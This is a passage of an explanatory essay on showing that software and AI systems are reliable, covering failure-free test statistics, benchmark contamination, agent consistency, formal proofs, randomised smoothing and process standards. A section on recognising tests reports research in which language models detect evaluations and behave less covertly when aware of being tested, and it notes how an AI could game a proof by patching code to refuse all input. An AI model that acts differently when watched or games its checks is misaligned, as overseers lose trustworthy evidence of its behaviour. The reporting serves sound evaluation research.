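Some systems avoid this problem because testers can run them much faster than users do. Butler and Finelli calculated that if software receives one input a month in use, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testers would need only 16 days to reach the expected first failure. Similarly, X-ray software that reads one film a second could read 230,000 archived films in less than three days. But testers also have to determine whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli point out. For X-rays, that takes a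 radiologist much longer than a second.

Cars have to be tested at the speed of traffic, so showing that they are safe can take years. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock applied the formula for failure-free trials and found that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. If driverless cars did cause deaths at the 2013 rate, measuring their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars.

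Injuries and minor crashes are more common than deaths, so a few million failure-free miles would be enough to test for them. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to *Fortune*, but they did so in public service rather than in a trial before the service began.

### Cases drawn as in use

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper because assessors had told Ladkin about developers who wanted to calculate a reliability figure by putting the failure-free hours from their records into the formula. They conclude that this "generally won't work", because the records rarely meet the conditions the mathematics needs.

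One condition is that inputs occur as often in the test as they will in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the frequencies must be identical, not merely similar. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The maker's records don't contain that combination because nobody counts maintenance as normal use. If the combination occasionally occurs at a new customer's site, the software will fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match those in the records.

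The relevant conditions can also be ones nobody has thought of. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on satellite navigation signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Littlewood reports that the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear station went through the sort of test needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But the test cases were not statistically representative of real demands, so the engineers could not calculate a failure rate directly from the results. Experts instead weighed the tests together with other evidence and agreed on a weaker claim of 1 in 1,000.

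A hospital can avoid this problem by testing on every urgent film that arrives over some period, including the badly exposed ones. It could also measure the miss rate separately for large findings and for small ones half hidden behind the heart, then weight the results by its own mix of patients. Another hospital could reuse the same measurements with different weights. This weighting works only if the categories capture whatever makes films difficult, and the case of the jammer is a reason to be cautious about assuming they do.

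### Judging the outcomes

The formula also works only if someone notices and counts every failure in the test. If radiologists checking the results catch only half of the software's misses, the hospital needs about 9,200 urgent films with no observed miss, instead of 4,603, to support the same claim. The misses they overlook probably won't be a random half, because a shadow that is hard for the software to detect may also be hard for a radiologist to detect. Misses on films that the software signs off without a radiologist's review may never be counted.

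Even a correct count of failures can be too crude. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. In their example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that a driverless car's safety monitor meets a very strict accuracy target. After a long run without failure, the assessor is 95% confident that the monitor has the required level of reliability. The monitor then fails once. Salako and Muhammad calculated how much more failure-free operation would restore the 95% confidence, assuming the least favourable prior beliefs that the assessor's evidence allowed.

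Recording the type of each failure made no difference when there were no failures, but it made a very large difference after one. For a monitor that had made about 900 billion correct classifications, an assessor who knew the type of the failure needed about 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who did not. Under weaker assumptions about how rare each type of failure could be, no finite number was enough.

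An assessor can regain confidence too soon after a failure if the record doesn't say what kind of failure it was. Suppose the record shows that a monitor missed a danger. A sceptic can argue that a good monitor would hardly ever miss a danger and that almost all its errors would be false alarms, so the miss is strong evidence that this monitor is bad. The sceptic can't make that argument if the record shows only "a failure". Hospitals that log "AI error" without saying which kind have the same problem. Salako and Muhammad's analysis assumes that somebody has judged each outcome correctly, so wrong judgements would add to the uncertainty.

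### Independent trials

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the trials are independent and the chance of failure stays the same. Suppose the hospital's 4,603 urgent films come from about 1,530 patients with three films each, and the software reads each patient's three films either all correctly or all incorrectly. The hospital then has only about 1,530 independent trials, enough to rule out miss rates above 3 in 1,000 at 99% confidence.

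*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) argues that such problems are so common that engineers should distrust most of these statistics. One of its hypothetical programs has a counter that returns to zero after 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times and fails the next time. Another mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. Among international standards, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, while the aviation standard DO-178C rejects failure rates for software.

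These examples are good reasons to check the conditions, but they don't show that the method is wrong where the conditions hold. Ladkin and Littlewood say much the same about programs with memory, and note that some protection systems reset themselves completely after each demand. X-ray software that reads every film from the same starting state is similar. Daniels and Tudor point out that a million copies running for an hour are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. This difference matters more for software that runs for months without a restart.

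An assessor may be unsure whether the trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how this doubt affects a safety claim. In one example, an assessor is 75% confident before testing that a system fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises and then falls, because a very long run of successes starts to look like a sign that the test cases are all easy or that nobody is noticing the failures. In some scenarios, a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none, because they show that the tests can find faults.

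The decline in confidence disappears if the assessor has good reason to think the system may have no faults, because having no faults would also explain the long run without failures. Confidence then levels off below certainty.

### The version in use

A test result applies only to the version tested. Daniels and Tudor say engineers should repeat the whole test for every new release and every change of hardware. If a hospital needs four and a half years to collect the urgent films for a test, and the maker releases an update each year, the hospital will probably never finish testing any one version.

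The practical solution is to keep the films. Once radiologists have established which are urgent, the hospital or the maker can run each new version of the system on the whole archive over a weekend. But the archive is then a fixed test set, and its results become less trustworthy the more often people use it.

### Fresh samples and fixed test sets

The European Union was still drafting its AI Act when Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, criticised it for demanding large amounts of documentation without setting any testable level of quality. Doms works for TÜV Austria, a certification company. They argued that conformity assessment should rest on three things:

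1. A definition of the domain that is precise enough for someone to draw random cases from it. For X-ray software this would cover the machines, the positioning of patients and who the patients are.
2. Minimum performance requirements that come from an analysis of the risks.
3. A test on cases drawn independently and at random from that domain after the maker has finished training the system.

The hospital's limit of 1 miss in 1,000 is an example of the second. For the third, the hospital could use urgent films that arrive after the maker delivers the software, since the software could not have been trained on them.

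Nessler and colleagues reject the idea of an official test set designed to be representative. They consider fixed benchmarks legitimate in research, where the aim is to compare methods, but a certificate concerns one particular product. Once a company has to pass a fixed test set to sell its product, they argue, information about the set will sooner or later reach the training process, perhaps only through what the engineers remember.

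Test scores can overstate reliability even when nobody cheats. Suppose a maker tries ten versions of its software on the same 300 urgent films, and each version misses an average of 5 in 1,000 such films. Each version has a 22% chance of a perfect score. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version gets a perfect score is about 92%, and the maker would naturally release that version even though it is no more reliable than the others.

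The well-known programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified has stopped being useful in this way. It is a fixed collection of real programming problems with automatic tests for the solutions. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that it audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so a reader could no longer tell whether the scores were too high or too low.

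Fresh samples are expensive because radiologists have to read every case. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw more cases from critical groups and correct for this afterwards, or to use some artificial cases, provided they have a strong mathematical argument for doing so in that application. A secret archive held by a third party is a cheaper compromise, although the maker learns a little about its contents from each score. Testers can also use an archive to check whether a new version does worse on old cases, which doesn't require a random sample.

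They go too far, though, in saying that careful definition of the domain and statistical testing are all that separates a trustworthy system from a careless one. By their own account, random sampling doesn't measure resistance to deliberate attack. The aircraft and car examples also show that nobody can collect enough samples to measure the rate of very rare failures.

### Software without a single domain

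A hospital can describe the films its X-ray software will receive, but nobody can describe everything people will ask a general-purpose assistant, which may get a question about tax law in one message and a request for a poem in the next. Nessler and colleagues thought testers could still sample typical opening prompts and measure how often the answers are correct, but they saw little hope of testing the rest of the conversation this way. Users who dislike an answer rephrase the question until they get what they want, and a good average on random prompts doesn't predict what answers they can get by rephrasing.

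Long tasks make it harder for AI agents to be reliable, and harder to show that they are. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failed step ruins the task, an agent completes a 100-step task with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such tasks, it must get about 9,999 steps in 10,000 right, and showing this at 99% confidence takes around 46,000 steps without a failure. Agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the 37% is only an illustration.

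Some mistakes, however, are hard to undo. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a day's work in simulated organisations where other language models played their colleagues. In one task, the agent was a television programming director whose schedule had changed. It offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. It later wrote that no date was confirmed, but the advertiser already had the offer. The agent made this kind of mistake in two of its three attempts at the task and did everything right in the other.

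Most benchmarks for agents that operate computers report results from single runs, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out. CoworkerBench repeats each task three times. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues made 20 runs of each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. They measured consistency as the estimated chance that an agent succeeds 20 times in a row, averaged over the tasks.

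| Agent | Tasks | Success on a single run | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra 6.2 | CoworkerBench | 68.2% | 50.0% (3 runs) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Li and colleagues | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 runs) |
| Kimi-K3 | Li and colleagues | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 runs) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Li and colleagues | 51.7% | 10.9% (20 runs) |

The single-run scores hide large differences in reliability. Qwen3.8-27B solves 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but a user can count on it for few of them. Claude Opus 5 is much steadier. Its success rate is 66.5%, so if every task were equally hard for it, it would succeed 20 times in a row only about 3 times in 10,000. The actual rate is 47.5%, because it handles about half of the tasks almost without fail and most of its failures fall on the others. A business could find out which tasks the agent does dependably and give it only those.

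Success in every run is still weak evidence of reliability by the standards of the X-ray requirement. Twenty successes in 20 runs of one task rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 14%. Three successes in three runs rule out only rates above 63%. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent with consistent results may still vary in the steps it takes and in what it costs to run. Varying steps make it harder for auditors to check that the agent followed the rules.

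Neither benchmark is a random sample of anyone's work. For CoworkerBench, coding agents generated 3,354 tasks and researchers kept 100. At least one of four models had failed each of those 100 tasks at least once. The 68.2% therefore does not estimate how often the agent would succeed in a real office.

Test results also depend on the mix of work. On average, the agents passed 92.8% of technically difficult checks but only 61.3% of those that called for discretion and fairness. An index of general ability correlated closely with how well models did on most checks, but only weakly with whether they kept information confidential. A company choosing an agent for its personnel department can therefore learn little about the agent's discretion from general scores.

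Failed runs can also be hard to recognize. Li and colleagues found that many ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, leaving no obvious sign of failure. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade runs without giving them the specific checks for each task, four missed more than half the failures. A company that uses a language model to supervise its agents may therefore record far fewer failures than it has.

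### Recognising a test

Testing also relies on software behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut emissions only during the test, until American regulators exposed the practice in 2015. Testing such software for longer doesn't help, because it only measures more precisely how the car behaves in tests.

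Language models can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people.

A test that a model recognizes is misleading only if the recognition changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. Covert actions became much rarer in tests, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

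The hospital can test X-ray software by letting it read incoming films for several months while radiologists work as before, without seeing its output. An agent that sends e-mails or makes payments is harder to test this way, because its later steps depend on how people respond to its earlier ones, and people can't respond to messages it never sends.

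## What mathematical proof can show

A test covers a sample of inputs, and the rarer a failure is, the larger the sample has to be. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set at once. It has the form

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad M(x) \text{ has property } P$$

A mathematical proof can show that a model $M$ of a system and its surroundings has a property $P$ for every input in a set $X$. If $X$ contains every file smaller than 64 megabytes and $P$ is that the program does not crash, the proof rules out even a crash that only one file in a trillion would cause. The proof does not depend on how often each file arrives, so it carries over from one hospital to another if both use only inputs in $X$ and $M$ describes both installations.

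A proof makes a claim about all inputs, so even a small error in the definitions or the model may invalidate the whole proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that a bug report claims only that some failing input exists, which anyone can check by running it.

An X-ray product contains ordinary code, which opens the image files and orders the queue, and a trained network, which scores the images. Proofs about the code have become much easier to produce, but proofs about networks still cover rather little.

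### Proofs about ordinary code

For years the standard example of a verified program was seL4, a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system that controls what other programs may do). Its research group, Trustworthy Systems, counts 7,500 lines of verified C code, 200,000 lines of proof and about 25 person-years of work, including design and documentation. The proof shows that the code meets its specification for every input, which implies that the kernel never crashes.

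People wrote that proof by hand. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

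Specifications usually take experts a long time to write, so the project based them on the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are short programs that pass random bytes to a library and check for crashes. The project's software compiled each library and a fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor, and generated the statement that this program never crashes. Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs, and Rocq's checker accepted or rejected it. If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the statement for the patched version. An AI could easily cheat by patching a library to refuse every file, since such a library never crashes, so the project penalised and audited patches.

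The total reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but length is a poor measure of how much a proof establishes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical proof in the project at about 600,000 lines, three times as long as the whole seL4 proof, and it establishes much less. The paper also reports that seL4 took 20 person-years to verify and only 2 to build. In a few weeks, Claude did a narrower job many times over, one that nobody would have paid experts to do.

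### What one of the proofs covers

Each proof shows that the compiled program for one fuzz test exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no memory-safety error (such as reading beyond the end of a stored file) and no failed check. The proof relies on a model of a RISC-V processor running a single-threaded Linux program with a fixed amount of memory. The result holds for every operating system response that the model allows, and wherever the program's data sit in memory.

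Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes. If a test compresses a file, decompresses it and checks that the result equals the original, the proof also establishes that the two match. If a test checks only for crashes, the library could return a wrong answer every time and the proof would still be valid.

Lim and colleagues show how narrow a proved claim can be with a small invented library that opens a file, reads part of it and closes it. The fuzz test reads once, and a proof shows that the test never crashes. But the library has a bug that appears only on a second read. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte file and then asks for another 40, the library reads 16 bytes past the end. Any program may legitimately read twice, so the library is faulty even though the theorem about the test is true.

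Lim and colleagues also found that, across 29 libraries, the fuzz tests called an average of 22.1% of the available functions. The figure was 58% for zlib, a widely used compression library, and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format. They wrote broader test programs that try any permitted sequence of calls and reach 89.3% of the functions on average. These programs are harder to prove because the prover has to find a fact about the library's internal state that stays true after every possible sequence of calls, so Lim and colleagues have released them as challenges.

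Other projects in autumn 2026 chose their properties more deliberately. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app, including that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. A computer can check the 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to read and trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that the proof depends on. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V and much more common. A hospital whose computers use x86 cannot assume that a proof about a RISC-V program covers the same library on its own machines, because the compiler produces different machine code for each processor.

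Proofs like these could make the X-ray software somewhat more reliable. Suppose it fails to flag 8.2 in 1,000 urgent films, 0.2 because the code that opens the image crashes and 8 because the network gives the film a low score. A proof that rules out the crashes would bring the rate down to 8 in 1,000.

### Bounding what a network can do

A trained network is a program, and it would be fairly easy to prove that it never crashes. But its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set in training, and nobody can say in advance what each one is for. Verifiers for networks therefore usually prove how the network behaves on inputs close to a given example, most often that small changes to an image do not change the answer.

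A toy network shows how they do it. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Two hidden units each compute a sum and replace it with 0 if it is negative, and the score $y$ is the difference between them:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The network flags an image if $y$ is above 0.05. The original image has $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, which gives $y = 0.3$. The verifier has to show that the network still flags the image if each pixel changes by up to 0.1.

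1. It writes down the range of each pixel: $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. It carries these ranges through the hidden units. The sum $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and so does $h_1$. The sum $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.1.
3. It combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$ and gets $y \ge 0.1 - 0.1 = 0$. That is below 0.05, so nothing is proved yet. The bound is too pessimistic, because $h_1$ is lowest when $x_1 = 0.5$ and $h_2$ is highest when $x_1 = 0.7$, and one image cannot have both.
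4. It splits the problem in two. If $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x_1 - x_2 \ge 0.1$. If $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, then $y = 1 - 2x_2 \ge 0.2$. In both cases the network flags the image, and the proof is complete.

Verifying a network with 300 hidden units could require checking as many as $2^{300}$ cases, a number with 91 digits. Practical verifiers avoid most of them by bounding each unit's output between two straight lines, which tracks how the bounds depend on the pixels. They split the problem into cases only where the result is still too loose. A run ends with a proof, an image that violates the property, or no answer in the time allowed.

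In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used mathematical proof to check properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which used 45 networks with 300 hidden units each. One property was that, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed, a network never advises that all is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property covers every such situation within those ranges. The researchers could state it because each network had only five inputs, all physical quantities.

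So far, proofs about larger networks have established weaker properties. In 2022 an annual competition for verifiers added an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers set in training. Verifiers could prove some of the competition's properties for this classifier, but each was only that it would give one particular photograph the same label if some pixels changed slightly. In 2024 Jason Gross, who later worked on the Anthropic and Theorem project, and colleagues proved a minimum accuracy for tiny networks, built like language models, that pick the largest of a few numbers. The hospital also wants an error rate, but the researchers had a task with an exact definition and could treat every list of numbers as equally likely.

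### Randomised smoothing

For large image classifiers, a different method called randomised smoothing gives guarantees without examining the network's insides. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave it its standard form in 2019. The user makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to the network combined with this vote, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network.

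Suppose the winning answer comes up with probability $p$, which is above one half. The smoothed classifier then provably gives the same answer for every image closer than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, so $R \approx 1.16$.

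The formula comes from the least favourable case. Suppose a flat boundary separates the images with the winning answer from all others, at distance $d$ from the original image. A noisy copy stays on the winning side with probability $p = \Phi(d/\sigma)$, so $d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Moving the image a distance $r$ straight towards the boundary lowers the probability to $\Phi((d-r)/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $r$ reaches $d$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows that no other shape of boundary makes the probability fall faster.

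Nobody knows $p$ exactly, but the user can estimate it by sampling. If the network gives the same answer on all 688 noisy copies, then $p$ is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, by the same formula that gives the length of a failure-free test. The trials are independent here because a computer draws the noise. But the hospital has to run the network hundreds of times for every film.

A radius of 1.16 is small. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such networks, it allows every pixel to change by about 0.005, slightly more than one step on the usual scale of 256 shades of grey. Alternatively, it allows one pixel to turn from black to white, but not two. More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but hides details the network needs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49%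 of test images. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by adding a second network that removes the noise.

### From "proved" to "reliable"

A radius certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, which can be undesirable for a chest X-ray. When a film 40 cm wide is reduced to 224 pixels across, each pixel covers about 1.8 mm. Suppose a nodule about 9 mm wide covers a square of 5 by 5 pixels and changes the brightness of each by 0.2. The film with the nodule is then at distance $0.2 \times \sqrt{25} = 1.0$ from the same film without it. If the smoothed classifier calls the clear film normal with a certified radius of 1.16, the certificate guarantees that it will also call the film with the nodule normal, and so miss the nodule.

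The same problem occurred in ordinary code at a chemical reactor, which overheated after its computer responded to a fault by leaving all "controlled variables" unchanged. Nancy Leveson described the case forty years ago, and Shaw discusses it in the keynote. The programmers could have correctly proved that no output of the program changes after a fault. The mistake was in translating what the engineers wanted into a specification. Shaw thinks this step is especially hard to check because it requires understanding both the plant and the program.

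AI may make such mistakes more common, because it can now write the specification as well as the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a program that translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language. Researchers gave it a deliberately false step, which said that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is 45). The program declared $x$ to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In another study the paper cites, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations were acceptable to the computer, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original.

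The claim "this scan shows an urgent condition" has no exact statement to translate, so better translation would not help. Nobody has a formula for determining from the pixels of a film whether the patient is in danger. The hospital could define an urgent film as one that a panel of radiologists has labelled urgent, but a proof about that finite list of films would be no more than a test. It could train a second network to define urgency, but then a proof would show only that the two networks give the same answers.

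Certificates around labelled films avoid the definition by extending a radiologist's label for one film to the films nearby, but new patients' films are not nearby. If a patient stands slightly to one side and each pixel changes by only 0.02, the new film is at distance 4.5 from the old one, far outside the radius. The hospital can compute a certificate for each new film, but it has no label for that film yet, and the certificate can have a large radius even when the software is wrong about a collapsed lung. Results such as 71% on ImageNet are averages over a test set, so, like any other test score, they depend on the mix of images.

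Even with a good specification, a proof holds only if its assumptions are true. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test in which an AI agent attacked a compression program written and verified in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it had found two bugs. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses and that the proof assumed to be correct. A 156-byte file could trigger either one.

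Users of a verified program therefore need to know what its proof assumes. *What the Proofs Assume* explains this for the seL4 kernel. Faults may remain in the startup code, in hand-written assembly and in the handling of caches. The proofs that information cannot leak do not cover leaks through timing. seL4's developers add that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties do not capture.

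Many network verifiers also rely on the hidden assumption that arithmetic is exact, but real networks round at every step. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used the rounding errors to make altered images that networks misclassified, even though the networks had passed verification against such alterations.

Proof can still be strong evidence about the parts of a program it covers. seL4's developers quote a study of compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. The researchers spent about six years of processor time testing the verified compiler CompCert and found no errors of the kind they had found in the core of every other compiler they tested. The bugs in the compression program were also outside the proof, as one would expect. Keles wants people to say which properties of which program they have verified, instead of saying "verified software". A hospital could then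 check whether any of those properties concerns missed films.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nonetheless think that AI systems should come with formal guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues, calls for a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that harm occurs in at most one case in a million.

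Proponents of this approach have answers to several of the objections above. An AI can propose a plan or write a program, which the verifier can check without understanding the network. The world model can be uncertain, as long as it is cautious enough to include what really happens. If observations stop matching the model, the system can switch to a simple backup. AI can also help write the models and specifications, which people would then review.

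Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, replied in the same year that a proof is only about symbols. To prove that an AI's action will not harm anyone, he argued, researchers would need detailed models of bodies and societies, and measurements to put into them, and neither exists or is likely to exist soon. A cautious model does not easily solve this problem, because if it allows for everything that might happen to a patient, hardly any action can be proved safe.

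The proofs of autumn 2026 support one part of the programme. Its supporters had predicted that AI would make proofs easier to produce, and for some ordinary code it has. But these proofs were about processors and message protocols, which people could model exactly. Lim and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty has shifted from constructing proofs to deciding what to prove, which is where Dickson expected it to be.

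The programme would probably have to settle for a different specification for the X-ray software, because nobody can state formally that it never misses an urgent film. The hospital can state formally that the software never removes a film from the radiologists' queue, and that no film stays behind newer ones for more than four hours. Both properties concern ordinary code, and a proof could cover every film and every possible score from the network. Whether a radiologist reads the film in time would still depend on how many radiologists are on duty.

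## What a documented development process can show

Suppose two hospitals receive copies of the same X-ray software, with identical weights (the numbers that training sets in a network). One copy comes with records of the requirements, the source of every training film, who labelled it, and every test and change since. The other comes with no records. The two copies give the same score to any given film, so they miss the same patients. A careful process may have helped to make the software good, but the records affect only what an assessor has reason to believe about the software, not how it behaves.

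An invented example shows how much full development records can matter. Suppose good products miss 0.5 in 1,000 urgent films and poor ones miss 5 in 1,000. Of the products with full records, 80% are good, compared with 20% of those without. Assessors at two hospitals know these figures, but each sees only one copy of the software. The assessor whose copy has full records starts out 80% confident that the product is good, and the other starts out 20% confident. Both then run the software on the same 300 urgent films and see no misses. By Bayes' rule, the first assessor's confidence rises to 94% and the second's to 49%. After 4,603 films without a miss, both would be practically certain that the product is good, and the records would hardly matter.

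Records are therefore most useful where testing has to be short. How useful they are depends on figures like the 80% and the 20%, which hardly anyone has measured for real software.

### Practices that depend on the possible harm

The best-known process standard for software is aviation's DO-178, now in version DO-178C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts conformance with it as a way to meet the airworthiness rules for software. The standard sorts software into levels by how much harm a failure could do. At Level A a failure could be catastrophic, and at Level D its effects would be minor. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) reports that developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D.

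Many of the objectives concern documents and checks on them. Developers write high-level requirements, break them down into low-level ones and turn those into source code. They must be able to trace each requirement forward to its code and back again, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains. If the X-ray product had to meet the standard, the requirement that no film stays behind newer ones for more than four hours would lead to a low-level requirement for a timer, then to the timer's code and its tests. Developers would have to explain any code that they couldn't trace back to a requirement.

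Level A also sets a strict rule for tests, called modified condition/decision coverage. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If the code flags a film when its score is above the threshold and it shows a chest, this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the score too low, and one with only the body part wrong.

*Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper by Graydon and Holloway, points out that no objective in DO-178C directly measures how the software affects safety, or even whether it is correct. Each objective concerns something an assessor can check, such as whether somebody reviewed the requirements.

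IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronics, has four safety integrity levels. It recommends more demanding practices for the higher levels and also gives each level a range of failure probabilities. For a system that acts only when needed, level 2 corresponds to a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and level 3 to one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000 is on the border between the two. Using level 3 practices does not by itself show that software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands.

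The standard's users have never agreed on what following the practices for a given level entitles anyone to claim. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at the two researchers' work of twenty years earlier, calls it "astonishing" that there was still no agreement.

The standard also doesn't cover how confident an assessor should be that a system has reached its level, according to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They show that this matters a great deal. Suppose an assessor reads the maker's records and becomes 99% confident that the X-ray software misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 urgent films. That sounds ten times better than the hospital needs. But if the assessor can say nothing about the other 1%, the software might in that case miss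 every film. The chance of a miss on the next urgent film could then be as high as

$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0101$$

This is about 10 in 1,000, ten times the limit. To bring the worst case down to 1 in 1,000, the assessor would have to be 99.91% confident in the stronger claim, and it is hard to imagine process records that could justify that much confidence.

### Littlewood's two objections

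DO-178B, an earlier version of the aviation standard, set no numerical targets for software because, according to the standard, none of the methods examined for estimating how likely errors were to remain after verification could be trusted enough. Littlewood observes that readers must then assume the recommended practices are somehow enough to meet the requirement of one failure in a billion flight hours. He objects to this on two grounds.

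Few people have recorded how reliable software built by a particular process turned out to be in use. Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* makes this complaint and compares software with cars. American authorities keep records of every fatal road accident, and one study used such data to show that the stiffness and height of pickup trucks make them more dangerous to other drivers. No agency keeps comparable records of deaths caused by software. Some companies can predict the defect rates of their own product families, but there is hardly any data for the industry as a whole.

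His other objection would hold even with plentiful data. A record of past projects gives an average, but the hospital is buying one product. Suppose ten products from the same process miss an average of 1 in 1,000 urgent films. Nine of them might miss 0.1 in 1,000 and the tenth 9.1. A buyer would have a 90% chance of getting software ten times better than the limit and a 10% chance of getting software about nine times worse, and the records would not show which.

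Factories have less of this problem because bolts from one production line are much alike, and testing a sample reveals a lot about the batch. Copies of a program are even more alike, but the maker's next program is a new design, so testing one program reveals less about the next.

### Aviation's good record

Defenders of process standards usually reply that aviation has relied on DO-178 for decades and has an excellent safety record. By 2014 the Airbus A320 series alone had made over 62 million flights, according to Rushby and colleagues. Littlewood accepts that the service records of civil aircraft have borne out claims engineers made before the aircraft entered service. Bishop and colleagues report a similar case from the nuclear industry. After the Sizewell B station was licensed, engineers tested its protection software on statistically representative demands, and the results supported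 the experts' figure of 1 failure in 1,000.

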